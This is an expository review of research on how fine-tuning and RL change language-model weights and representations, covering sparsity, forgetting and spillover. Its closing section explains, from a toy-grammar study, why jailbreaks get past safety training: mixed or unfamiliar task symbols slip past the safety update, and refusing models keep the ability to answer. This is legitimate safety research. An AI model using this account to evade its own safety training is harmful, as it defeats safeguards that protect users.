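| DeepSeekMath 7B | 68.5% | 68.1% |

For DeepScaleR and DeepCoder, the strict figures come from Zhu and colleagues, and the looser ones come from *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026). The other figures come from an appendix by Mukherjee and colleagues, who also tried a threshold of 0.00000001, which is close to an exact count. The stricter rule lowers the figures for four of the six models by more than 20 points.

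Zhu and colleagues then raised the learning rate, which makes every update larger. Most of the sparsity disappeared, as expected if the seemingly unchanged weights had been receiving updates too small to survive rounding. They also cite another group's experiment, in which storing the weights in 32 bits removed most of the sparsity without improving performance. Both results are evidence against Mukherjee and colleagues' interpretation that about 70% of the weights in the PRIME run were untouched throughout training.

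### Why RL moves weights less than SFT

Rounding also applies to SFT, so it cannot be the whole explanation. Zhu and colleagues propose that an RL update has three stages. The training method limits how much the model's behaviour can change in one step, the structure of the pre-trained weights steers the update away from their principal directions, and rounding then hides the smallest changes.

The first stage has the best support. On-policy RL makes some of the model's own answers more likely and others less likely, so each step changes its output probabilities only slightly. Zhu and colleagues measure that change by its KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. If a step changes the outputs by a KL divergence of at most $K$, then for small steps

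$$\|\Delta\theta\| \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{2K}{\mu}}$$

The left side is the size of the weight change. On the right, $\mu$ is how sensitive the output is to movement in the least sensitive direction the update uses. The bound is tight only if $\mu$ is not too small. A large model probably has many directions that barely affect its output, and the bound allows a lot of movement along them.

Measurements of outputs are consistent with this account. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compares next-token probabilities before and after training in Qwen2.5-32B. RL substantially changed the probabilities at few positions in the text, and SFT did so at many more.

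Mukherjee and colleagues found that the similarity between the training text and the model's own output predicts the share of weights left unchanged better than whether the method is SFT or RL. When they applied SFT to correct answers that the model itself had written, 91% of the weights were unchanged. DPO on text unlike the model's own left only about 7% unchanged. Removing an explicit penalty on KL divergence from an RL run lowered the unchanged share only slightly, from 69.8% to 68.8%. This fits Zhu and colleagues' account, in which on-policy training limits the change even without a penalty.

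Zhang and colleagues offer an explanation at the level of single weights. For weight $i$, the average gradient $g_i$ obeys

$$|g_i| \le a\sqrt{F_i}$$

Here $a$ depends on the strength of the training signal, and $F_i$, the Fisher information, measures how much a slight change in weight $i$ alters the probabilities of the model's own answers. A weight has low Fisher information if it affects all the likely next tokens in the same way. For example, "She drank a cup of" might continue with "tea" or "coffee". A weight that makes words for drinks more likely would raise both, so their relative probabilities would stay about the same. The researchers found this pattern for many weights. When a model trains on its own text, such weights receive only small gradients.

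In on-policy distillation, the model writes its own answers, as in RL, but a stronger teacher model scores every token. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation*, applied SFT, on-policy distillation and RL to Qwen3-8B. By the strict count, SFT left 8.1% of the weights unchanged, distillation 51.6% and RL 77.2%. With other teachers, model sizes and data, distillation left between 49% and 57% unchanged.

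SFT used a peak learning rate ten times higher and ran for more steps, so it can't be compared cleanly with the other methods. Distillation and RL started from the same model with the same learning rate, but distillation changed about twice as many weights in fewer steps. A denser training signal evidently changes more weights, even when the model generates its own training text.

Some models don't fit the general pattern. Wu and colleagues, who ignored differences up to 0.00001, found that SFT left 60% of one maths model's weights unchanged, while RL left only 47% of another's unchanged.

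### Does RL avoid the principal directions?

The theory's second stage is the most interesting and the hardest to establish. Zhu and colleagues measured how far fine-tuning rotates the directions along which each matrix acts most strongly, called its principal directions, and found much less rotation after RL than after SFT. In one layer, Shen and colleagues found a rotation of more than 10 degrees after SFT, about 1 degree after distillation, and less than half a degree after RL.

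Small rotations do not by themselves show that anything steers the update. Zhu and colleagues prove, using a standard theorem, that the rotation $\phi$ of the top $k$ directions satisfies

$$\sin\phi \le \frac{\|\Delta W\|_2}{\sigma_k-\sigma_{k+1}}$$

where $\|\Delta W\|_2$ is the spectral norm of the update and the denominator is the gap between two neighbouring singular values of the original matrix. This holds for any update, whatever produced it, so a smaller update has less room to rotate anything. RL updates are much smaller than SFT updates, as Altaf's measurements of OLMo 2 showed. A test of steering would have to compare an RL update with a random update of the same size, and this comparison is with SFT.

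Zhu and colleagues also rebuilt each matrix from its strongest directions alone and called the largest entries of the result "principal weights". RL changed fewer of these than chance would predict, and it changed more of the weights that were small to begin with. Shen and colleagues also found that RL disproportionately changed small weights. The smallest 30% of weights made up 73% of the weights that RL changed, 54% of those that distillation changed and 32% of those that SFT changed.

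Rounding would produce much of this pattern. A small update is enough to change the stored value of a small weight, but a large weight needs a larger one. Weights that are large in the rebuilt matrix are usually large in the original too, so RL could appear to avoid principal weights even if it updated all weights by the same amount. Zhu and colleagues found that the principal weights RL did change mostly had small original values, which is also what we would expect from rounding.

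The same problem affects their finding that different RL runs change many of the same weights. They compared five RL versions of one 1.5-billion-parameter model, trained on different data with different algorithms. In a middle layer, the overlap (intersection over union) between the changed weights was 55% to 60%, against 37% to 47% by chance. The changes formed visible stripes along rows in the query, key and value matrices, and along columns in the output matrix. But the same weights were small at the start of all five runs, so rounding alone would raise the overlap above chance. A better baseline would pick random weights similar in magnitude to the changed ones.

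### The rotation experiment

Zhu and colleagues tried to show that the pre-trained weights cause this pattern by altering some attention layers of Qwen3-4B without changing what the layers compute. In each layer, the value matrix produces a vector that the output matrix later takes as input. Rotating that vector with a matrix $R$ and then rotating it back leaves the layer's result unchanged, since $RR^\top$ is the identity matrix. Building the two rotations into the value and output matrices, however, makes their individual weights completely different. In one layer they also shuffled the order of the attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block.

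When the altered model was then trained with RL, the positions that changed in the altered layers overlapped with those from an ordinary run only at chance level, while the overlap in the untouched layers stayed high. The positions that RL changes therefore depend on how the pre-trained weights are laid out, not just on the data or the reward.

This supports a weaker claim than the one Zhu and colleagues make. They take it as strong causal evidence that the model's geometry steers the updates. Rotating a matrix in this way keeps its singular values and rotates its principal directions with it. Under plain gradient descent, the update would rotate too, so its relation to the principal directions would stay the same and only the positions of the changed entries would differ. The rotation also changes which weights are small, and so which changes survive rounding. The overlap would therefore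 probably collapse whether or not RL avoids the principal directions.

### Training on or off the principal weights

A more direct test fixes the trainable weights in advance. Zhu and colleagues did this with a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and averaged its scores on four maths benchmarks:

| Weights free to change | Share of weights | Score after 320 steps | Score after 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
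| All | 100% | 57.4 | 58.6 |
| Principal only | 50% | 53.8 | 55.4 |
| Non-principal only | 50% | 55.4 | 56.9 |
| Small only | 59% | 56.7 | 57.8 |
| Non-principal or small | 74% | 56.2 | 58.4 |
| Random | 74% | 55.3 | 56.9 |

Training only the principal weights gave the lowest score both times. Training only the weights that are non-principal or small, which should do better according to the theory, scored higher than training a random set of the same size. But most of the differences are one or two points, and rounding again puts the principal weights at a disadvantage.

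That problem affects evidence from adapters less. PiSSA is a variant of LoRA that starts from the principal directions of the weight matrix. In RL on two small models, it did no better than ordinary LoRA, and at higher learning rates it often collapsed early in training. Moving a model along its principal directions therefore seems risky in RL, but it can still be useful, since TinyLoRA works entirely within those directions.

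The theory also has to fit the results on Fisher information. Zhu and colleagues argue that RL moves weights where the output is least sensitive, and use principal weights as a stand-in for sensitivity because measuring it directly would take too much computation. Zhang and colleagues estimated sensitivity directly and found many of the largest gradients at the most sensitive weights, which were also the most useful to train. Both findings could be right, because the optimizer and rounding affect how much a gradient changes the stored weight. But they make it doubtful that the weights with visible changes are the ones with the largest gradients.

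### The optimizer changes the count

AdamW divides each weight's update by the typical size of its recent gradients, so weights with tiny gradients move about as far per step as weights with big ones. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) makes no such adjustment, so a tiny gradient gives a tiny step, which rounding then removes.

*Do We Need Adam?* found that SGD's much sparser updates did not reduce accuracy. On six benchmarks, Qwen3-8B averaged 55.8 with SGD and 55.6 with AdamW when answer length was limited, and 70.0 and 69.5 with longer answers. Tests of two intermediate optimizers show that AdamW changes more weights because it divides updates by gradient size. An optimizer that keeps this division but drops momentum, a running average of past gradients, left 86% of the weights unchanged. One that keeps momentum but drops the division left 99.99% unchanged, the same as plain SGD.

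These counts ignore differences up to 0.00001, so a strict count would probably find more changes under SGD. Even so, the number of changed weights is a poor guide to how much a model has learned, because two runs can reach the same accuracy while one changes hundreds of times as many weights as the other.

### Merging models after RL

Merging combines separately trained models without further training, usually by averaging their weights. Sparse updates ought to make this easier, since two models that each change few weights should seldom interfere. Wu and colleagues found the opposite. They averaged pairs of seven-billion-parameter models that shared a starting point:

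| | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 86.0 | 71.5 |
| Two RL models, mean of their scores | 89.1 | 76.3 |
| The same two, merged | 82.4 | 63.0 |
| Two SFT models, mean of their scores | 86.5 | 58.5 |
| The same two, merged | 94.2 | 71.9 |

The merged RL model did worse than the model its two parents were trained from. On MATH, the contrast makes SFT look slightly better than it was, because one of the SFT models had fallen to 45.5 and merging only brought the score back to the starting level. On GSM8K, the merged SFT model did better than either parent.

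Wu and colleagues attribute the failure to the directions of the RL updates, which were nearly at right angles to each other. In the RL pair above, 11.5% of the weights had changed in both models, and about half of these had moved in opposite directions.

Such conflicts cannot be the only cause, however. The changes made to a maths model and a coding model conflicted in only about a tenth of the weights that had changed in both, but averaging the two models still cut the score on a coding test from 36.6% to 15.2%. Settling each conflict in favour of the model more sensitive to that weight reduced the losses, but the merged seven-billion-parameter model still scored below the average of the models it combined.

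These results also limit what one can infer from overlap between runs. Even if different RL runs update the same weights, they may reach different solutions.

### What comes from rounding and what comes from training

Most of the exact zeros in an RL update result from limited numerical precision. A weight counted as unchanged has usually changed slightly, by less than about 0.4% of its value. The count therefore depends on the number format and the learning rate.

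The hidden movements still have no effect on the model that people use, because it runs on the rounded weights. Any change RL makes to that model's behaviour therefore comes from the weights whose rounded values changed. When training and text generation run on separate machines, the training machine normally has to send the other a full copy of the weights, about 14 gigabytes for a seven-billion-parameter model. Miahi and Belilovsky instead sent only the bfloat16 values that had changed, about 140 megabytes, and the receiving machine rebuilt the model exactly.

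The weights move only slightly because of how the model is trained. On-policy RL mostly adjusts the probabilities of answers the model already gives, and its gradients and learning rates are small. This may be one reason RL tends to preserve a model's other abilities. Training also pushes some weights harder than others, as the success of the subsets chosen by Fisher information shows. It is plausible that RL updates specifically avoid the principal directions, but most of the evidence would look similar if the updates were simply small and rounding hid the changes to larger weights. Repeating the measurements on 32-bit weights and comparing the results with random updates of the same size would separate the two explanations.

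## What changes in the model's representations, and why general abilities survive

When a fine-tuned model fails at a task it used to do, it may have lost the ability, or it may still have the ability but no longer use it. Counting the altered weights does not show which happened, and the model's answers can be the same in both cases. To find out, researchers have to examine the model's activations or train it further.

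### A wrapper over an old ability

This is hard to study in ordinary language models, because nobody knows exactly how they perform a given task. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, used small transformers whose abilities they had chosen. They made some of these models with Tracr, a tool that converts a program directly into transformer weights. They trained others to count letters in strings generated by an artificial grammar.

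In one version of the counting experiment, 99.9% of the pre-training examples asked for the number of a's in a string, and 0.1% asked for the number of b's. The researchers then fine-tuned the model to count b's, using strings that usually or always had one more b than a, so the model could take a shortcut by counting the a's and adding one. After fine-tuning, the model did well only on strings that fitted this pattern, and its accuracy at counting a's had collapsed.

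Jain and colleagues suggest that the model still counts a's internally and that fine-tuning has added a small step after the counting. If $f$ is the old ability and $g$ is the added step, which they call a wrapper, the model now computes $g(f(x))$. They tested this explanation in three ways.

They first removed the neurons whose removal would most help the model count a's again. When fine-tuning had used a low learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored most of the old ability and lowered accuracy on the new task. The search for these neurons used examples of the old task, so it was itself a kind of training. But it could only delete parts of the model, so it probably didn't build the ability from nothing.

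The second test used a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a piece of information from a model's activations. For most of the fine-tuned models, probes predicted the number of a's about as well as they did for the original. They did noticeably worse only when fine-tuning combined the shortcut with the higher of two learning rates.

The third test was reverse fine-tuning, which trains the fine-tuned model on its original task again and measures how quickly the ability returns. Fine-tuning had lasted 10,000 steps. A comparison model that had never learned to count a's needed about 4,500 steps to learn, and learned only at the higher learning rate. If b's had been common in pre-training, so that the model had already learned to count them, the fine-tuned model could count a's again after only 100 to 1,000 steps. In the version with the shortcut, it needed about 3,000, roughly a third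 fewer than the comparison model.

Jain and colleagues repeated the test on language models that write children's stories. They pre-trained the models to include features such as plot twists on request, fine-tuned them to stop writing twists, and then trained them to write twists again. The table shows the two models whose share of stories with twists had fallen as low as that of a model that had never seen any:

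| Steps of reverse fine-tuning | 0 | 30 | 300 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twists removed, higher learning rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Twists removed, lower learning rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| No twists in pre-training | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The fine-tuned models recovered most of the ability within 300 steps, while the comparison model took up to 3,000 to reach the same level. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, so each probably comes from only a few stories. Four other fine-tuned models still put twists in 31% to 69% of their stories before the reverse training began, so fine-tuning had not suppressed the ability very well. The training loss is stronger evidence, because it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level the comparison models never reached.

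All these models were small, and fine-tuning used learning rates 10 or 100 times lower than the pre-training average. Stronger training could do more than add a wrapper. In the Tracr models, the higher learning rate changed which letters the model attended to, but only when the training strings contained no shortcut.

### Strengthening a circuit that already exists

Fine-tuning can also improve an ability, which again raises the question of whether the model has learned a new method. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied this in Llama-7B and three models fine-tuned from it. The models read a list such as "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q" and completed the sentence "Box F contains the". Each list had seven boxes, so guessing among the objects would give 14% accuracy.

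The researchers first looked for the attention heads that Llama-7B uses for this task. They ran the model on a normal list and a scrambled one, copied activations from the scrambled run into the normal run along one path at a time, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer fell. They found a circuit of 72 heads. Some locate the right box in the list, others pass on its position, and a last group uses that position to fetch the object's name.

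To test the circuit, Prakash and colleagues replaced the output of every other head with its average, which removes whatever that head contributes to a particular answer. They then used the same 72 heads in the fine-tuned models:

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy, whole model | Accuracy, original 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | – | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% |
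| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

The original circuit survives fine-tuning. It recovers 88% to 97% of the fine-tuned models' accuracy, whereas random sets with the same number of heads scored 1% or less.

However, the two models trained on arithmetic improved by 16 points, and the original circuit accounts for only 6 or 7 of those points. When the researchers searched these models for circuits, they found 175 heads in each, including nearly all of the original 72. The additional heads do the same jobs as the original ones, so fine-tuning seems to have kept the same method and increased the number of heads that carry it out.

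To find where the improvement came from, Prakash and colleagues copied activations from the fine-tuned models into Llama-7B. Copying only the outputs of the heads that fetch the object raised Llama-7B to the fine-tuned models' accuracy. Since Llama-7B could use these activations, the original and fine-tuned models must still represent the information in much the same way. That helps to explain why other abilities can survive, because the parts of the model that rely on these representations can still use them. The study covers one task and one family of models, and the circuits leave out the MLP blocks, which the researchers kept intact throughout.

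### Similar activations, different features

Fine-tuning can appear to change a model's activations very little. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) started from a version of Gemma 3 1B that already followed instructions and has 26 layers. Chopra trained four copies on different tasks, three with 2,000 examples and one with 50, then compared activations before and after fine-tuning using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The similarity was at least 0.96 in every layer measured.

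Chopra then used sparse autoencoders to compare the features in those activations. A sparse autoencoder is like the crosscoders described earlier, but learns its dictionary of features from one model instead of two. The dictionaries here had up to 262,144 features, and each autoencoder was trained to reconstruct an activation, a list of 1,152 numbers, as accurately as possible by combining a small number of them. Chopra used autoencoders trained on the original model and kept them fixed, so any difference in the features had to come from the fine-tuned model's activations.

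| Task | Layer | Similarity of activations | Similarity of features | Share of change along one direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 7 | 0.996 | 0.874 | 79% |
| | 22 | 0.960 | 0.557 | 33% |
| School maths | 7 | 0.996 | 0.894 | 68% |
| | 22 | 0.968 | 0.708 | 17% |
| Calling software tools | 7 | 0.999 | 0.949 | 75% |
| | 22 | 0.976 | 0.873 | 18% |
| Refusing harmful requests | 7 | 0.998 | 0.898 | 89% |
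| | 22 | 0.980 | 0.707 | 20% |

The contrast between activation similarity and feature similarity has several possible explanations. Two equally long activations with a cosine similarity of 0.96 still differ by 28% of their length. The autoencoder also sets each feature to zero below a threshold, so a small change in the activation can switch a feature on or off. And an autoencoder trained on the original model may describe the new activations less well. Repeating the comparison with random changes of the same size would show how much of the drop in similarity reflects a change of meaning.

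The last column comes from a singular value decomposition of the changes in activations across many tokens. At layer 7, near the input, most of the variation lies along one direction, so fine-tuning on these tasks mostly pushes activations one way or the other along it. At layer 22, the variation is spread over many directions, and the change depends on the token in more complicated ways.

Chopra also looked up descriptions of the features closest to the main directions of change and had a language model sort the features into seven categories. One category held features with no apparent connection to anything an assistant does, such as trivia about particular people or places. On the three tasks other than refusal, it made up 40% to 70% of the features and was the largest or joint largest category in both layers.

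This suggests that fine-tuning changes many features unrelated to the task, but the evidence is weak. Each of these tasks and layers had only ten or eleven features, and the sorting model was told to use the "unrelated" category whenever it saw no connection. A direction of change can also lie close to a feature that has no effect on the output, so the fine-tuned model may perform other tasks as well as before even though many of its features have shifted.

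### Reading the training subject from activations

Chopra subtracted the average change, the part shared by every token, before looking for directions. After narrow fine-tuning, that average can be the most revealing part of the change. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* found that the average change on the first few tokens of unrelated text indicates the subject of the training data.

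To measure how much the average change reveals, the researchers asked an AI agent to work out what each of 33 models had been fine-tuned for. The agent received a list of words that the model associates with the average change, along with text the model wrote when the researchers added that change to its activations. It could also ask five questions of the fine-tuned model and the original. It identified the general subject for 91% of the models. An agent that could ask 50 questions but had no information about activations did so for 39%.

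To test what the average change does, the researchers in the same study reset the fine-tuned model's activations to their original values along this one direction only. All three models became worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and two became better at predicting ordinary web text. The change therefore helps with the training subject but does some harm elsewhere, as expected from overfitting. For example, if every training example is about baking, the model can reduce its errors by always favouring text about baking.

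Ordinary chat training, which has no such constant subject, left little or no readable trace. When the researchers mixed the fine-tuning data with an equal amount of web text, the agent could no longer reliably identify the subject. In one small Llama model, though, the mixture also weakened the false beliefs the training was meant to instil. Experiments on narrowly fine-tuned models may therefore make the effects of fine-tuning look simpler than they are.

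### Where in the network the change appears

Chopra found larger changes in later layers, and this pattern is very common. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (Billa, 2026) measured it in 15 models with 110 million to 6.9 billion parameters, including two that are not transformers. Billa compared activations before and after fine-tuning at seven depths, ignoring differences that a rotation could undo. In 189 of 190 runs with standard training methods, activations changed more in layers closer to the output.

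How steeply the change grew with depth depended on the architecture. The last of the seven depths accounted for 41% of the total change in BERT-base, 47% in the smallest Pythia model and 98% in GPT-2. The rise was also usually steeper for tasks that differed more from pre-training.

One explanation is that later layers receive larger updates because they are closer to the output, where the model's errors are measured. Billa tested this by rescaling every update so that each layer's weights moved by the same proportion, 0.1% of their size per step. This should have removed the pattern if larger updates were its only cause, but it persisted in most cases for BERT, GPT-2 and OPT, whose layers run the attention block first and then the MLP. In small models that run the two blocks side by side, the pattern became much weaker or disappeared. But when Billa trained larger models to predict text,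 it appeared in both designs. In Pythia, it was absent at 160 million parameters and clear at 1.4 billion.

Changes in activations build up from layer to layer, so a large change in the last layer's activations does not mean that the last layer's weights caused it.

A different test identifies which layers' updates the new behaviour needs. Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, restored the original weights in a few neighbouring layers of a fine-tuned model and measured how much worse it became at its new task. Across five models, each fine-tuned on five datasets, the layers that mattered most for one dataset usually mattered most for the others. The average rank correlation between datasets ranged from 0.61 to 0.87 across the models (1 would mean identical rankings).

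Liu and colleagues could also predict the ranking before fine-tuning. The important layers tended to be those where the original model's activations changed most from one layer to the next. In the chat version of Llama 2 7B, these were roughly layers 8 to 14 of 32. The prediction hardly worked for the version without chat training, so it may apply only to models that have already learned to follow instructions.

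These results are compatible with Billa's, because updates in the middle of the network can matter most to the new behaviour even if their effects on activations are largest near the end. Billa did not test instruction tuning or training on human preferences, and Liu and colleagues tested only SFT.

### When fine-tuning does cause forgetting

General abilities do not always survive. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports the results of ordinary SFT on a large set of maths problems, with averages over six maths benchmarks and six others that cover general knowledge, instruction-following, truthfulness and safety:

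| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, before SFT | 17.6 | 36.5 | 26.7 |
| Maths, after SFT | 25.7 | 37.8 | 25.7 |
| Other benchmarks, before SFT | 41.6 | 54.1 | 47.3 |
| Other benchmarks, after SFT | 43.3 | 52.7 | 41.1 |

With the same training data, the Llama model improved on the other benchmarks, but the smaller Qwen model lost six points. Averages also understate some of the damage. The larger Qwen model lost only 1.4 points overall, but its instruction-following score fell from 64.2 to 54.5, while its scores on three knowledge and reasoning tests rose by two or three points each.

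Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared forgetting after SFT and RL in *RL's Razor*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on maths, science questions and tool use, and a seven-billion-parameter robot-control model on picking up a can. For each method, they trained dozens of models with different settings so they could compare models that had learned the new task equally well. Models trained with RL scored almost as well as before on unrelated benchmarks. Models trained with SFT did similarly well on the new tasks but worse on the unrelated benchmarks, most of all after training on maths.

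To find out why, Shenfeld and colleagues used a small network that they could train to completion many times. It first learned to classify pictures of clothes and to tell whether handwritten digits were odd or even, and then trained further on the digits alone. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even number, so there were many ways to be right. The researchers checked how well various measurements predicted the loss of accuracy on clothes:

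| Measurement | Variation in forgetting explained ($R^2$) |
|---|---|
| Change in outputs on the new task (KL divergence) | 96% |
| Size of the weight change, three measures | 34–58% |
| Size of the activation change, two measures | 52–55% |

The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from its original answers. This measure explained 71% of the variation in the language models, and developers can calculate it without testing any of the old abilities. The update's sparsity and rank did not help predict forgetting, because the sparsity came from rounding and every method produced full-rank updates.

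On-policy RL keeps this divergence small because it works with answers the model already gives. Suppose a model gives one correct answer 60% of the time, a second correct answer 20% of the time, and a wrong answer 20% of the time. Discarding the wrong answers and keeping the others in proportion gives 75% and 25%. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that this is the closest always-correct distribution to the original model's, as measured by one form of KL divergence. The divergence here is $\ln(1/0.8) \approx 0.22$. SFT on a dataset that contains only the second answer would push the probability of that answer towards 100%, where the divergence is $\ln(1/0.2) \approx 1.61$, about seven times as large.

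They also prove that RL converges on the closest correct solution, but only under idealised conditions that real networks do not meet exactly. KL divergence depends on which of the two models comes first, and the proofs use the opposite order from the best predictor of forgetting. This matters little in the digit experiment, where the order used in the proofs explained 93% of the variation.

RL differs from SFT both in training on the model's own answers and in making wrong answers less likely. Shenfeld and colleagues tested the two differences separately on the science questions. Training only on the model's own correct answers preserved old abilities about as well as full RL did. A method that used wrong answers, but took all its answers from elsewhere, caused about as much forgetting as SFT. The protection therefore comes from training on the model's own answers. This fits Mukherjee and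 colleagues' finding that SFT on such answers leaves most weights unchanged.

However, SFT can cause less forgetting than RL. In the digit experiment, the researchers worked out which set of correct labels was closest to the network's original answers, and the network forgot less after SFT on those labels than after RL. This is the best evidence that the change in outputs helps cause forgetting rather than just accompanying it, though it comes from a very small network.

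*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* instead restricts the weights directly, by adding a penalty for changing how a matrix acts between its strongest input directions and its strongest output directions. It does not penalize other changes. The researchers chose these directions because they partly overlap with those to which the model's loss is most sensitive. In the first attention layer, a block covering 5% of the possible combinations of directions accounted for about 20% of the squared gradients, four times its proportional share.

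With the penalty, Qwen2.5-7B scored 39.2 on maths, compared with 37.8 after ordinary SFT, and its scores on the other benchmarks dropped by 0.7 points instead of 1.4. With a method that gives more weight to tokens to which the model already assigns high probability, the drop was 0.4 points, but the maths score fell slightly below that of the original model. The penalty therefore seems to strike a better balance between improving maths and preserving other abilities, although the differences are small.

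These studies measure forgetting with benchmark scores, which cannot show whether an ability is gone or only suppressed. In Jain and colleagues' experiments, a model that failed completely at an old task could relearn it in a few hundred steps. Reverse fine-tuning the SFT models would show how much of their lost ability is only suppressed.

### Small weight changes with wide effects

Although fine-tuning moves the weights very little, a few training examples can change a model's outputs on inputs unlike them. Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues call this spillover, and in *Local Edits, Global Spillover* they prove that it must happen under certain conditions. One of their motivating examples comes from an earlier study, in which fine-tuning a language model to use archaic names for birds led it to adopt a 19th-century persona on other subjects too.

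A simple model shows how a tiny update can also affect inputs it wasn't trained on. Suppose the model's output is a weighted sum of 10,000 input numbers, and we want to raise the output by 1 for an input of all ones. Gradient descent does this by adding 0.0001 to every weight. The total size of the update, measured by the square root of the sum of squares, is only 0.01. For another input with ones in half of its positions and zeros elsewhere, the same update raises the output by 0.5, half as much as for the training input.

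An input whose ones and minus ones cancel out would not be affected at all. Spillover therefore depends on whether other inputs respond to the same combination of weights as the training example. Awasthi and colleagues call this tangent-space overlap and write it as $\gamma$. To find it, one considers every direction in which the gradients of the training examples could move the weights. For each direction, one measures how strongly a step of fixed length changes the outputs on the other inputs, and $\gamma$ is the weakest of these effects. The theorem then gives a lower limit:

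$$\text{spillover} \ge c\left(\frac{\gamma\,\|r_0\|}{\sigma_{\max}}\right)^2$$

Spillover here is half the average squared change in the outputs on other inputs. $\|r_0\|$ is the size of the model's initial error on the training examples, so a bigger correction causes more spillover. $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest effect that a step of the same length can have on the outputs for the training examples, and $c$ is a constant. (The original formula also has a factor for the scale of the outputs, set to 1 here.)

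The formula does not include the size of the weight change, and the proof assumes this change is small enough for the model to behave almost like the weighted sum in the example. A low learning rate or a penalty on weight changes therefore does not prevent spillover if the model still learns its new examples. In experiments with linear and simple non-linear models, the overlap predicted spillover, but how similar the inputs themselves looked did not.

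The theorem assumes a squared-error loss and very few training examples, whereas language models normally use a different loss and often thousands of examples. Because $\gamma$ is the weakest effect in any direction, it tends to shrink as examples are added. The guaranteed spillover then shrinks too, though the actual spillover may still be large. The theorem also doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. Both the improvement in the Llama model's general scores after training on maths and the decline in the Qwen models' scores would count as spillover.

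## What safety training changes, and in which layers

Experiments on safety training mostly suggest that a model that refuses a dangerous request is still able to answer it. Researchers have worked out the mechanism in some detail in small models and have tried to find the layers responsible in larger ones.

### An artificial language with unsafe requests

Jain, Lubana and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the wrapper experiments, later studied safety training in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024). They started from the observation that a request's danger usually comes from combining a task with an object. For example, "design a bomb" is unsafe, but "design a bicycle" and "give the history of bombs" are not.

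They built an artificial language with the same property. A grammar whose rules have fixed probabilities generates a string of symbols that acts as the object. Two task symbols accompany the string. Each stands for a fixed substitution of one symbol for another, and the model must apply both in turn. Partway through the grammar, the possible phrases fall into two kinds. Most tasks are safe with one kind and unsafe with the other, so a model cannot judge a request reliably from the task or the string alone.

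The researchers pre-trained a small transformer on this language and taught it to follow instructions. Safety training then taught it to carry out safe requests as before and to answer every unsafe one with a special symbol that stood for refusal. They compared three methods:

- Supervised safety fine-tuning makes the preferred answer more likely.
- Unlearning does the same and also makes the unwanted answer less likely.
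- DPO also uses both answers, but compares their probabilities with those in the model before safety training.

With all three methods, the activations for safe and unsafe requests formed separate clusters, most clearly in the later layers. DPO and unlearning separated them more than supervised fine-tuning did. The unsafe cluster also stretched along one direction, which accounted for about 62% of its spread, compared with 12% for the main direction of the safe cluster.

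### Directions the original weights do not use

To explain the clusters, Jain and colleagues examined the update to the first matrix of the MLP block. Their account relies on the idea of a null space, which is the set of inputs that a matrix turns into zero. A two-dimensional example shows how it works:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad \Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0.5&-0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

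$W$ adds the two numbers in its input and puts the sum in the first position of the output. The input (1, −1) therefore gives zero, and the null space of $W$ consists of all multiples of (1, −1). The second position of the output is always zero, so $W$ produces no output in the direction (0, 1). The relevant null space here is that of $W^\top$, which is $W$ with its rows and columns swapped, and it consists of all multiples of (0, 1).

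The update $\Delta W$ writes only to the unused direction, and only when the two input numbers differ:

| Request | Input | Output before the update | Output after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | (1, 1) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Unsafe | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 1) |
| Unsafe, but similar to a safe one | (1.1, 0.9) | (2, 0) | (2, 0.1) |

Before the update, all three requests produce the same output. Afterwards, the output for the ordinary unsafe request has a component that the original weights could not have produced, and the rest of the network can turn that component into a refusal. The output for the safe request stays the same.

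Jain and colleagues found that, in the trained models, the output directions of the safety updates lay mostly outside those the original matrix used, and that unsafe requests triggered the updates much more strongly than safe ones. Real weight matrices seldom have an exact null space, so the researchers treated an output direction as unused if it fell outside the set that holds 99% of the matrix's squared size.

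The output half of the pattern needs a baseline, because even a random update would lie mostly in unused output directions. The first MLP matrix usually has about four times as many outputs as inputs, so at least three-quarters of its output directions are unused before fine-tuning. Ordinary instruction training is the informative comparison, and its updates lay in the unused directions much less than those from safety training.

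Adding different multiples of the update to the original weights mainly changed the model's behaviour on unsafe requests, which supports this account. Adding more than the full update made the model trained with supervised safety fine-tuning more resistant to attack, and it still handled safe requests well.

The last row of the table shows why some unsafe requests get past safety training. A jailbreak is a request reworded so that a model answers what it would normally refuse. In the artificial language, some jailbreaks combined a safe task with an unsafe one. Others used task symbols that appeared in the model's earlier training but not in its safety training, much like a request in an unusual language. After DPO, jailbreaks succeeded between 31.5% and 97.2% of the time, depending on the type. The more successful types produced activations closer to those of safe requests, so the update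 barely affected them. However, the researchers analysed only successful attacks. Comparing them with failed attacks of the same type would be a stronger test.

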